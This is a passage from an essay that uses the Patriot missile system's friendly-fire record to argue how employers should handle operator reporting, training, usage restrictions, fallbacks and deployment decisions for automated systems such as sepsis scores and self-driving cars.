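The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists changes including satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that identified objects better. Crews also began to train on incidents like those in Iraq and learn how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong.

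A major software update followed, meant to correct many of the problems from the war. Before its operational test in 2006, Hawley's team saw soldiers complete the scheduled training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The software had improved, but Army evaluators concluded that it required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

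Hawley reported that, as of 2017, Army courses were not substantially longer and similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software. The incidents were especially common when events departed from the script and crews faced something they hadn't seen before. Practising the failures from Iraq had evidently not prepared crews well for other failures.

### Reports that someone has to answer

Hawley found an administrative reason why the Army did not act on some lessons. When an Army test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme's manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an evaluator monitors progress. When the same test reveals poor training, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible for training, which don't have to reply. Testers had repeatedly labelled problems with Patriot as training issues to fix later, and most of those problems were never addressed.

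An employer can give every operator's report a deadline and a person responsible for it, whether the remedy is new software or new training. Operators should report what the system did, what they expected and what they did next, including surprises that caused no harm. Developers should reply with whether they could reproduce the problem, which versions have it, and what operators should do meanwhile. "We don't know yet" is a useful reply if it comes with a temporary precaution. The developers should then send the answer to every site that uses the system, because a nurse at another hospital, for example, may meet the same problem.

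These reports can also show that an update has changed where the system makes errors. If drivers send in three reports about bicycles in the week after version 5 arrives, the company should compare them with reports from version 4 before concluding that the drivers are being too cautious. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the errors haven't changed, since operators can't report a failure they haven't noticed.

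### When the knowledge cannot be passed on

When developers don't know where a system fails, or operators can't recognise the failure in time, the employer can narrow the conditions in which people may use the system, require a fallback, or decide not to deploy it. The Army tried several restrictions on Patriot, with mixed results.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance barred crews from using its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little danger of hitting a friendly aircraft. The restriction was sensible, but crews could still switch the mode on. They needed it against Scud missiles in 1991 because those engagements were too fast and complex to control by hand, and the Army kept relying on it afterwards. Because a written restriction is easy to drop after a success,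 the pedestrian-software company could instead program the car to refuse automatic driving at night when its sensors detect fog, and keep that limit until new tests justify removing it.

A restriction can also go too far. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in the war, so it caused no more friendly-fire deaths. But approval would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. Before restricting a system, an employer should ask what people will use in its place. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

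A fallback has to work before anyone has diagnosed the fault. A nurse who doubts a sepsis score can examine the patient, and a car that can no longer track the road may be able to slow down and stop. Operators need regular practice at fallbacks that depend on their own skill, because people who mostly watch a machine do a task get worse at doing it themselves. Hawley reports that this has been a significant problem for pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. He doubts that drivers of future self-driving cars will be able to stop what they are doing and take over smoothly in an unusual situation. A company that relies on the driver as its fallback should therefore measure how long drivers take to respond after an uneventful hour.

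If neither a restriction nor a fallback makes the system safe enough, the employer shouldn't deploy it. Hawley concluded from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The same is true of a learned system whose operators can't tell when it is wrong, however well qualified they are. An employer can therefore ask whether it would run the system unsupervised in those conditions. If the pedestrian software might miss one person in ten in night fog, and drivers can't see those people in time either, a driver behind the wheel doesn't make the software safe to use in night fog.
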